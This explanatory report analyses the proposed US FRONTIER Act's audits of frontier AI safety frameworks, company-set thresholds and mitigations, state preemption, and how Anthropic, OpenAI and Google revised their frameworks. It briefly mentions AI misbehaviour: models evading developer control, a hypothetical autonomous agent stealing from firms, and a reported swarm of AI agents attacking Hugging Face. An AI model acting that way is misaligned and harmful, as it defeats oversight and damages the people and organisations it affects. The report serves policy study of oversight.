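# Federal audits of frontier AI safety frameworks when the company sets its own mitigations

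## The audits Congress has proposed and what they would check

Bills in the US Congress would require outside audits of the safety frameworks of companies building the most capable AI systems. Each company would write and publish its own framework, a plan for preventing disasters. An auditor would then check whether the company follows the plan, and for the biggest companies a second body would judge whether the plan is good enough. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main House proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. By the start of December 2026, it had not become law and no federal audit duty was in force.

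### The bill's terms

The bill defines frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a broad body of data and can take on many kinds of task. It becomes a frontier model once its training has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts toward the total. Because computing is only a loose measure of danger, the duties can apply to a model that nobody has shown to be harmful and miss a smaller one that can do harm.

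A frontier AI framework is the developer's written set of technical and organizational protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Among other things, it has to cover the company's risk thresholds, meaning the capability levels at which the company treats a model as a possible source of catastrophe, and how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Federal regulations would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents. The bill doesn't define "mitigation", but in practice the word covers any measure that lowers a risk.

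Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in the bill than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
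- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and a risk does not count if it comes from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. The limit to a single incident could also exclude large losses. If an AI agent acting on its own stole $2 million from each of a thousand firms over a year, the losses would total $2 billion, but a company's lawyers could argue that no single incident crossed the threshold.

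If a model can talk a person with little laboratory training through growing and releasing a dangerous virus, its developer could use several mitigations. It could train the model to refuse such requests, run a second program that reads conversations and blocks the ones about pathogens, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. It could also guard the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make the model work, because a thief who copies them can strip out the refusals. The framework would describe how the company tests for the dangerous skill, what result crosses its risk threshold, and which mitigations it then applies.

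### Keeping the rules, and having rules that suffice

The proposal depends on a distinction between two checks. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the company followed its own framework, including whether it ran the tests it promised on schedule and applied the measures it had tied to the results. In an adequacy assessment, an outsider judges whether the framework and the mitigations are good enough for the risk, whatever the company promised. Records and interviews can usually settle whether a company complied. Judging adequacy requires a standard from outside the framework. Under the bill's standard, the assessor weighs a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk.

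Suppose a company's framework has one rule on biological weapons. Before each release, staff ask the model 200 virology questions, and if it gets more than 60% right, the company must run a pathogen filter on its chat app. A new model gets 71%. The company turns the filter on the day before release and keeps logs showing that it never went down. The compliance auditor correctly finds no violation. An adequacy assessor, however, should flag two gaps. The company also sells the same model to software developers through a separate interface, where no filter runs because the rule covers only the chat app. And nobody has tried to get past the filter, because the framework doesn't require it.

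A company can also fail a compliance audit despite having strong mitigations. If it promises monthly tests and runs eleven in a year, it has broken its framework, even though its mitigations may be the best in the industry. If compliance were the only check, a careless company that kept its weak promises would get a better result than this one, and lawyers might advise their clients to promise less. I think this is a stronger argument for adding an adequacy assessment than for dropping the compliance audit.

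A published promise means little if nobody checks whether the company keeps it. The bill would make breaking such a promise a violation subject to a civil penalty.

### From one audit to two

The two checks were originally part of a single review, called an "audit and assessment" in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in the U.S. House of Representatives on 4 June 2026. A licensed body would have both audited a developer's compliance and assessed the adequacy of its framework and mitigations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would have licensed these bodies, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The requirement applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They would have had to hire an auditor every six months,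 as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The arrangement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

The sponsors then split up the package. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, Saxena (2026) wrote in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, while the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The new text divided the single review into a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. A third party without a federal license could do the annual compliance audit, provided it was competent and neither it nor the company had a financial interest in the other. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would assess adequacy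 continuously and report at least every six months.

The sponsors also changed which duties apply to which companies. The July bill has three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The financial tests cover the preceding 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Outside check | Probable members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a frontier model | None | Laboratories with small budgets or almost no sales |
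| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Yearly compliance audit | Younger laboratories with some sales |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Yearly compliance audit and ongoing adequacy assessment | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |

The bill names no companies, so the last column is an estimate. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as firms that would meet the June draft's $500 million test. All five probably meet the higher July test too, because it adds up revenue and spending over three years. xAI's status may depend partly on its affiliates, since other companies Elon Musk controls could count toward the totals. It is harder to identify firms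 for the middle tier, but one like the French developer Mistral might belong there if one of its models exceeds the computing threshold and its spending reaches $1 billion.

The July bill would subject some companies to more checking than the June draft and others to less. For a developer with $200 million in yearly revenue and heavy AI spending, the draft required no audit, while the bill would require a compliance audit. For a developer with $1 billion in yearly revenue, the draft required a review of both compliance and adequacy. The bill would require only the compliance audit, because the developer's revenue over three years would total $3 billion, below the $5 billion threshold. If the company in the virus example were that size, no outsider would be required to point out the missing filter.

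Both money tests must be met at once, so a laboratory with no affiliates could spend $20 billion on frontier models and, if it had sold nothing, need neither a framework nor an audit. The Under Secretary could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets that official raise the thresholds but not lower them. This also applies to the computing threshold, so if better methods let developers reach today's frontier abilities with a tenth of the computing, those models could fall outside the law.

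The two checks would also start at different times. The first compliance audit would be due a year after enactment for companies that already qualify. The deadline for hiring an IVO would come a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take the work. With 180 days allowed for writing the licensing rules, that deadline could easily fall 18 months or more after enactment, and later still if no suitable applicant came forward.

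### What would happen to state audit laws

California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws, and the sponsors have changed their minds about how far a federal law should override (preempt) them. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use the models. Hendrix wrote that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO were among the groups that scrutinized this part. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy called the draft no basis for productive dialogue.

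The July bill was narrower. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that deploy AI, their protections for minors and their own procurement rules. The sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the statutes the clause targets. The change won over Public Knowledge, according to Rep. Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the remaining preemption and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

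In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, and to clarify some of the auditing provisions. The bill's timetable supports the first request. If state duties lapsed on enactment, a developer could go a year without a required compliance audit, and longer without a required adequacy assessment.

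Trahan has since moved further toward preserving state laws. On 19 November 2026 she released a section-by-section summary of an updated bill, according to her news release via Targeted News Service. The updated bill would replace the July clause with "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Her release said the full text would follow, but it was still unpublished on 29 November.

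It may be hard to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state could require a yearly compliance audit of every frontier developer, however small, but no adequacy assessments. Its law would cover more companies than the federal one but examine the largest less deeply. Broadband Breakfast, in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), raised the question of who would decide, and the published accounts of the revision do not answer it.

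Industry objects to a floor because it leaves companies with many sets of rules. At a 1 December panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued for a harmonized national approach and warned that conflicting state rules burden smaller firms most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, attacked a three-year preemption period. The June draft had such a period, but the sponsors' summary of the July bill mentions none.

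### The revised bill and the next Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also require developers to disclose, and let auditors examine, any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to develop new models with little human work. The July bill already partly covers this, since an IVO would have to assess catastrophic risks from a very large developer's internal use of its models. A separate audit duty could go further, for instance by applying to developers in the middle tier. Until the text appears, though, it is unclear whether the auditor would check a company's own rules for such work or judge whether the work is safe enough.

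Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That would weaken the bill's bipartisan support. Rep. Obernolte's office listed three Republicans and three Democrats as the original sponsors in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

As of 9 September, LegiScan's record of the July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed only its introduction and its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Later that month, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and thought the parts of the package could be combined in time for a floor vote in December. Broadband Breakfast's reports of 29 November describe the rewrite but mention no hearing. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce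 it under a new number.

They would do so before a different Congress. Democrats won the November elections and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. A Democratic House could pass Trahan's version without Republican votes, but most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and neither majority is near the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Some Republican support is therefore still necessary, so Obernolte's hesitation matters despite the large Democratic majority in the House.

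Auditing may be easier to agree on than the rest of the bargain. At the conference Saxena covered, Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. OpenAI, for example, supports outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. On 9 September it called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

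A voluntary version already exists. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a signatory that never hired its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that skipped its compliance audit would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day without one.

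## What the company decides in its own safety framework

The FRONTIER Act would list the subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, but leave most decisions about them to the developer. The approach comes from the states. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the June draft would have turned the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into nationwide standards.

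Those laws stay close to what the companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine schemes for governing frontier models, including six state bills and the voluntary commitments that 20 companies signed in Seoul. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate their models' risks. Only the less demanding state bills became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

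### Nine subjects

Section 4(a) of the U.S. House bill would require a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that applies to each of its frontier models. The framework would have to include "information relating to how such developer carries out" nine activities, lettered A to I.

| Item | What the framework must explain | What the company may decide |
|---|---|---|
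| A | How it incorporates widely accepted national, international and industry methods of risk mitigation | Which methods to draw on and how closely to follow them |
| B | How it identifies its risk thresholds | Which capabilities to measure and where each threshold lies |
| C | How it assesses models against those thresholds | Which tests to run, how often and with how much effort |
| D | How it reviews the results before deciding on release or internal use | Which result, if any, rules out release or use |
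| E | How it uses a third party to assess the risk of crossing a threshold and the effectiveness of mitigation | Which outsider to hire, when, and what to show them |
| F | How it reviews and updates the framework, and how it recognizes a substantial change to a model | What prompts an update |
| G | How it protects unpublished model weights from theft or tampering | Which attackers to prepare for and how much security to buy |
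| H | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | How to watch for incidents and what to do about them |
| I | How its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework | Who is in charge and who can stop a release |

Item B gives the company its most important choice, because it refers to "risk thresholds utilized by such developer" without specifying any. Congress would define the harm, such as more than 50 deaths from a biological weapon, but the developer would have to find something it can measure in a laboratory that indicates a risk of that harm. The company in the earlier virus example chose a score of 60% on 200 virology questions. It could also have satisfied item B with a score of 90%, or with a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help.

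The bill limits what the company can decide. A framework must address catastrophic risks as the bill defines them, so a developer with no procedure for a model committing large-scale theft on its own would be open to challenge. The company also couldn't redefine a critical safety incident, or give itself more than the 72 hours the bill allows for reporting one.

None of the nine items covers how the developer applies mitigations. Item A concerns methods of mitigation in general, while D and E refer to "such mitigation" as if an earlier item had covered it. California's SB 53 has a similar list but includes a separate item on applying mitigations in response to test results. The omission may be a drafting mistake, and the federal bill's definition of a framework does mention protocols to mitigate risk. But no item requires a company to tie specific measures to specific thresholds. A developer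 could write that once a model passes the virology test, senior staff will consider what to do, and a regulator would struggle to identify which item this violates.

On outside testing, the bill goes a little further than the laws of California and New York. According to CSIS, California's legislature added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York dropped a similar duty from its RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Both final laws require developers only to disclose whether they used an evaluator, while Illinois made outside evaluation mandatory in SB 315. Under item E, the developer must describe how it uses a third party. A court would probably read that as a duty to hire one, because the wording presupposes that the developer uses one. The wording is looser for the report that accompanies each new model, which has to state only "the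 extent to which a third party was utilized", and that could be zero. But item E has no rule on independence, so the company could hire a firm it had invested in, which it couldn't do for the yearly compliance audit.

The company could also withhold parts of its framework from the public. Before publishing information under section 4, a developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". Mitigations are risk-prevention mechanisms, so a company could redact them, even though they are the part outside experts most want to read. It would have to justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full text.

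The only audit required of a middle-tier developer would test its compliance with "a chosen framework", in the words of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that follows the bill.

### How far federal rules could narrow the choice

Section 3(b) could take some of these decisions away from the company. It gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue regulations setting "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". The regulations must address at least each requirement of section 4(a), and the Under Secretary must review them every year. For companies that already qualify, the first frameworks would be due a year after enactment, leaving about six months to adapt if the regulations came on time. If the regulations came late, the frameworks would still be due, and the companies would have only the nine items to guide them.

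The provision has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the regulations can only ensure that a framework covers every subject in reasonable detail. The company in the virus example would have to state its biological threshold and describe the test, but either 60% or 95% would satisfy the regulations. On the strong reading, the Under Secretary can prescribe what the framework contains. A regulation could set the threshold at 40%, or require a pathogen filter wherever customers can access the model.

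Several parts of the text favor the strong reading. "Minimum requirements" usually have some substance, and the words "at a minimum" allow the regulations to go beyond the nine items. Section 3(e) of the bill separately provides for regulations on the "approaches, formats, and procedures" of publications and reports, so if section 3(b) covered only headings and layout, much of it would be redundant. A yearly review also makes more sense for rules about testing and mitigation than for a list of headings. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan wrote that rules under the June draft, which was a different text, would set "minimum quality standards".

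Other evidence favors the weak reading. Item B describes the choice of thresholds as the developer's, and an Under Secretary who set them would be replacing that choice. Rep. Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow". Section 4(a) also never mentions the regulations under section 3(b), although the drafters made this kind of link elsewhere when they defined an IVO as a body licensed under section 5 and the regulations that section 3 calls for.

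This missing link could matter for enforcement because the civil penalties in section 4 apply to a developer that "violates this section". A company that published a framework covering all nine items but ignored a federal minimum requirement on security could argue that it had broken a regulation under section 3 but had not violated section 4, and so owed no penalty. The sponsors evidently intended otherwise, since the summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes frameworks as conforming to the section 3 requirements. The summary is not law, but adding a sentence to section 4(a) would remove the doubt.

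The text best supports a reading between these two. The Under Secretary could probably require every company to attach a mitigation to each threshold in its framework, apply it to every product that uses the model, and have someone try to defeat it before release. Those rules would close both gaps in the virus example, but the company could still raise its threshold to 95%. An Under Secretary who set the threshold itself should expect a lawsuit. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute.

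How far the regulations went would also depend on who wrote them. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An official who shared his view could write regulations that go no further than the headings, and a successor could add substance at the next yearly review.

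Even a strict regulator might have little to prescribe at first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act would face the same problem, and an agency is unlikely to develop those methods in 180 days.

### Changing the framework

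The company would also control when its framework changes. It must review the document at least once a year and update it "if such developer determines appropriate". If it makes a material modification, meaning a significant change to the framework or to how it assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk, it must publish a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need approval or have to give advance notice. A developer could raise a threshold, release a model the next day that it would have held back under the old threshold, and publish its justification four weeks later.

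The Under Secretary would write the criteria for deciding which changes are material. If those criteria applied to each change separately, a company could raise its virology threshold from 60% to 80% in four steps of five points and perhaps never have to explain the increase.

The bill doesn't set a standard for the justification, so the company wouldn't have to show that the risk was no higher than before or that it had considered an alternative. The bill's ban on knowingly inaccurate statements wouldn't apply either, because it covers only the transparency reports that developers publish with new models. A company that gave a false reason for weakening its framework might still face claims under general laws against deceiving customers or investors.

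It is also unclear how soon the public would see the revised framework. The justification has a 30-day deadline, but posting the framework has none. SB 53 requires a developer to publish both within 30 days. This gap may do little harm, because the compliance auditor checks the published framework, and a company that followed a weaker, unpublished version would risk an adverse finding. For a very large developer, an IVO would also examine the change, though its next report could be up to six months away.

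Trahan's rewrite of the bill could change these rules. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, list expanded incident reporting among her changes, but they list none that would take control of the thresholds or the timing of updates away from the company.

### What companies have done with this freedom

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been writing and revising such frameworks since 2023 or 2024, mostly with no law to constrain them. In Seoul in May 2024, all three promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

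Anthropic has made the clearest retreat. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In the October 2024 version, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would keep the risks at acceptable levels. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, in which case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

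Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the exception much larger. Anthropic dropped the general pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It committed instead to publishing risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

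The argument is serious, because a pause by one company might only shift customers and researchers to a rival. But the change also affects what an auditor could find. Suppose Anthropic keeps training a dangerous model before adequate safeguards are ready, while a competitor is close behind. Under the 2024 version, an auditor would have to ask whether the company had broken its main promise or could rely on the footnote. Under version 3.0, the same conduct could comply even though the safeguards were no better. The FRONTIER Act would hardly have affected the decision to change the policy. Anthropic published its reasons with the new policy, and the bill would have given it another 30 days to do so.

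A smaller change shows that the bill's deadline for a public explanation can fall after a model's release. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard planned for its next class of models, so that the standard no longer had to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. If the bill had been in force and the change had counted as material, the explanation would have been due on 13 June, three weeks after the release.

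OpenAI's changes are harder to interpret. Under the first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if it rated the risk after mitigations as medium or lower, and could develop a model further only if that rating was high or lower. The April 2025 version classifies models by capability, and allows the company to release one with "High" capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The new rule isn't necessarily weaker than the old one, because the earlier "high" rating took account of mitigations and the later one doesn't.

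The same revision loosens the framework more plainly by letting OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other company. An auditor could check whether the announcement appeared. It would be much harder to check whether the overall risk had grown, and the framework leaves that judgment to OpenAI.

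OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement came about five weeks after a July accident in which a swarm of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A federal agency that has to propose a rule, collect public comments and answer them could hardly have moved that fast.

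Google made fewer firm promises from the start. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, the company said that if a model reached its warning thresholds before mitigations were ready, it would pause further deployment or development or adopt other protocols, which left it wide discretion. In the version of February 2025, Google presented some mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations did the same. The reason resembles OpenAI's. Securing one company's weights does less good if thieves can steal a similar model from a less secure company.

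The companies also disagree about which dangers to track. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers, saying it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. Five months later Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Neither choice would obviously violate the FRONTIER Act, because the bill's list of catastrophic incidents covers manipulation only when it leads to a listed act.

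By early 2026, each of the three companies had made some of its protections depend on what its rivals did. This is a problem for item A, under which developers incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches. A practice shared by the three leading companies could reasonably be called widely accepted, so a developer could cite item A to defend an escape clause.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that sought a channel for whistleblowers in the bill, takes a harsher view. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that in the past two years all three leading companies have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside standard stopped them. The group gives no examples there. Anthropic's dropped pledge fits the claim well, but the OpenAI and Google clauses are weaker evidence because they allow the companies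 to lower safeguards and don't show that either has done so.

### Does the record support company discretion?

The usual case for letting companies write their own frameworks starts with how well they know their models. A developer's staff work with a model for months before outsiders see it, and they know how they trained it and where it has failed. ARI wants the government to have the final say on standards, but it accepts that the laboratories have deep technical expertise that should inform the rules. Companies also differ in their products and business models, which CSIS says partly explains why the industry prefers flexible frameworks. A threshold that suits a public chatbot, for example, may make little sense for a model that only a few security firms can use.

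This argument supports letting the company choose the tests, but gives much less support for letting it decide how much risk other people should bear. A virologist at the company may know better than any official what a score of 71% means for a novice trying to grow a virus. She can't work out from that how large a chance of an outbreak is worth accepting for a product launch, and her employer profits from the launch. The companies' knowledge advantage may also be shrinking. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that as models grow more powerful, it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do.

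Speed is the other main argument for letting companies decide. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, said that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" (Fathom, 2026). Anthropic's framework offers some support for his view. The company at first promised to retest its models at least every three months, then changed the interval to six months in 2024, partly to avoid rushed, poor-quality testing. If a statute had set the three-month interval, Anthropic would have had to keep rushing its tests until Congress changed the law.

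Freedman's argument, however, is about methods. Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard for adequate mitigation and leaving verifiers free to improve how they test for it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan likewise argued that private verification organizations are more agile than a federal regulator. That is a reason to have outside verifiers, but it doesn't show that developers should set their own standards. The yearly review in section 3(b) also exists to update regulations, even if the process is slower than a company editing its own document.

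The Institute for Security and Technology stressed that testing methods are not yet settled, which is a reason to doubt both official thresholds and the companies' own. If nobody can yet say reliably which test result signals a dangerous model, a company's 60% threshold is also a guess. The company can correct a bad guess faster than the government can, but it also has more reason to correct it in a way that allows a release.

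Companies have used their discretion for more than applying technical knowledge. Some important changes followed new evidence about models or tests, including Anthropic's longer testing interval and OpenAI's revision after the Hugging Face attack. But Anthropic's retreat from its pledge and the conditions that OpenAI and Google adopted rest on what competitors might do, and knowing more about one's own model doesn't help much with that problem. The companies' reasoning supports a common rule. If Anthropic is unwilling to pause because OpenAI might not, a requirement that binds both would remove much of the difficulty, at least among developers that US law can reach. It wouldn't bind a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in the United States, which is the best remaining argument for some kind of escape clause.

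The bill could let companies tighten their frameworks immediately but require them to publish any weakening, with reasons, 30 days before relying on it. This would keep most of the benefits of speed while making it harder to weaken a framework. The delay would sometimes be harmful, such as when a company needed to replace a broken test that was holding up a harmless model. In May 2025, Anthropic would have had to either delay Claude Opus 4 by about three weeks or meet the standard it had already published.

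## Auditing whether a company follows its own framework

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act sets out the yearly compliance audit, in which an outsider would check whether a company keeps the promises in its published framework.

### The yearly audit, step by step

The company first picks an auditor. No official has to approve the choice, and the auditor needs no federal license. The U.S. House of Representatives bill does require "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm with no such experts on staff could therefore qualify if it had contracted with them. The company may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result.

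The first auditor must be retained by the same deadline as the first framework must be published, so the auditor might receive a day-old document and have no conduct to compare with it. The bill doesn't set a date for finishing the audit or specify the period it must cover. The first audit of a full year's conduct might not begin until two years after enactment.

The auditor then compares the framework with the company's records, its systems and what its staff say. If the company revised the framework during the year, the auditor should judge its conduct by the version in force at the time, but the bill doesn't state this explicitly. A company that loosened a rule in November might argue that the looser text also covers what it did in March.

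The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with its framework. The report must also describe and explain any material deviations, give the company's rationale, and recommend improvements. It must include the methodology, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the people involved, any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature, all of which let readers judge the audit itself.

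The report must also include a detailed assessment of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow the rules. The auditor must consider whether the company has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them enough power to carry it out. Assessing these controls could expose a weakness before it leads to a violation. Suppose the company in the virus example kept its pathogen filter running all year only because one engineer remembered to check it. The auditor would find no deviation but should warn that nobody would check the filter if she left.

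Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. The bill doesn't specify who writes the summary, so the company could write it and emphasize the favorable findings. The Under Secretary would get an unredacted copy, because the bill requires one whenever a developer redacts a publication. The Attorney General, who would have to take a violator to court, could ask only for the redacted version, but could see an IVO's report on adequacy in full.

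Very large developers would probably get a second opinion on compliance from an IVO. After each IVO assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's determination of whether the developer conforms to its framework. The bill has no procedure for cases where the IVO and the compliance auditor disagree.

### What "substantially complied" leaves open

The bill doesn't define substantial compliance. Suppose a company promised monthly tests and ran eleven in a year. Most auditors would probably call that substantial compliance if the company skipped a month with no new model, but if it skipped the month before a major release, it missed the test that mattered most. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to judge how much the missing test affected the risk. The bill separates compliance from adequacy, but an auditor can't decide which deviations are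 material without some view of what makes a model safe.

If a company runs a different test from the one its framework promised, an auditor has to decide whether it still followed the framework. Courts have faced a similar question with building contracts. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), New York's highest court held that a builder who had installed a different make of pipe, of equal quality, had substantially performed the contract. The judges could compare the two pipes, but an auditor may have no agreed way to compare the two tests.

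The audit's standard is also looser than the developer's legal duty. Section 4(a) requires a developer to "comply with" its framework, without the word "substantially". A company could therefore receive a favorable report despite having broken the law in small ways. Officials might never learn about those violations, since the report has to describe only material deviations. Requiring the auditor to list every deviation it found, and to say which it considered material, would fix this with little extra work.

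### How a compliance review works in practice

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no practical guidance on reviewing whether a company follows its own framework, and set out how to do it in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They wrote mainly for companies that volunteer, and they prefer "review" to "audit" because "audit" often implies a legal duty and a more formal process. Most of their advice would also be useful to an auditor under the FRONTIER Act.

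The company must first choose whom to hire. The paper rates the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) high on risk management, compliance work, reputation and protecting confidential information, but low on AI expertise. Firms that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have the AI expertise but no experience with compliance reviews. The paper therefore suggests that an accounting firm lead the review and subcontract the technical parts. Its ratings are judgments about types of firm and are not based on a comparison of how well these firms review AI developers.

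The reviewer next decides what to look at. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources into four groups:

- **Structural sources**, such as organization charts and board minutes, show how the company intends to govern itself.
- **Procedural sources**, such as process documents and approval emails, show how it turns those intentions into steps.
- **Operational sources**, such as staff interviews and observed meetings, show what people do from day to day.
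- **Technical sources**, such as system logs, evaluation results and the reviewer's own tests, show what the models and safeguards did.

In the virus example, the organization chart would list the person responsible for the pathogen filter, and a process document would require staff to switch it on before release. An interview might reveal that nobody checks the filter during holidays, but only the logs could show whether it stayed on. A reviewer who read only the chart and the process document could certify the filter even if it had been off for a month.

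Employees may hide problems in interviews if they fear retaliation or if their pay depends on a successful launch. But they sometimes tell outside auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. The paper recommends anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection.

The reviewer also needs to turn general promises into questions that can be answered. The easiest method is to grade each commitment as written, for example as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. This works for a promise to test every six months but works poorly for a promise to seek appropriate feedback.

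A second method breaks each commitment into controls, specific measures that a reviewer can check. The paper's example is keeping a model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The controls could include assigning two named staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing the ways the model might cause harm every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls for each objective.

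Controls make an audit more definite, but the company, or a firm it hires, would usually write them before the review begins. That gives the company another chance to choose an easy test. For example, it could hold every promised meeting and still let its safety case go out of date because nobody at the meetings had read the latest test results. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the controls are enough to fulfill the commitment, and then check whether they exist.

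A third method grades how well developed each process is on a five-level scale, from improvised to continually improving. The authors think this would probably cost the company a lot and go beyond a compliance review.

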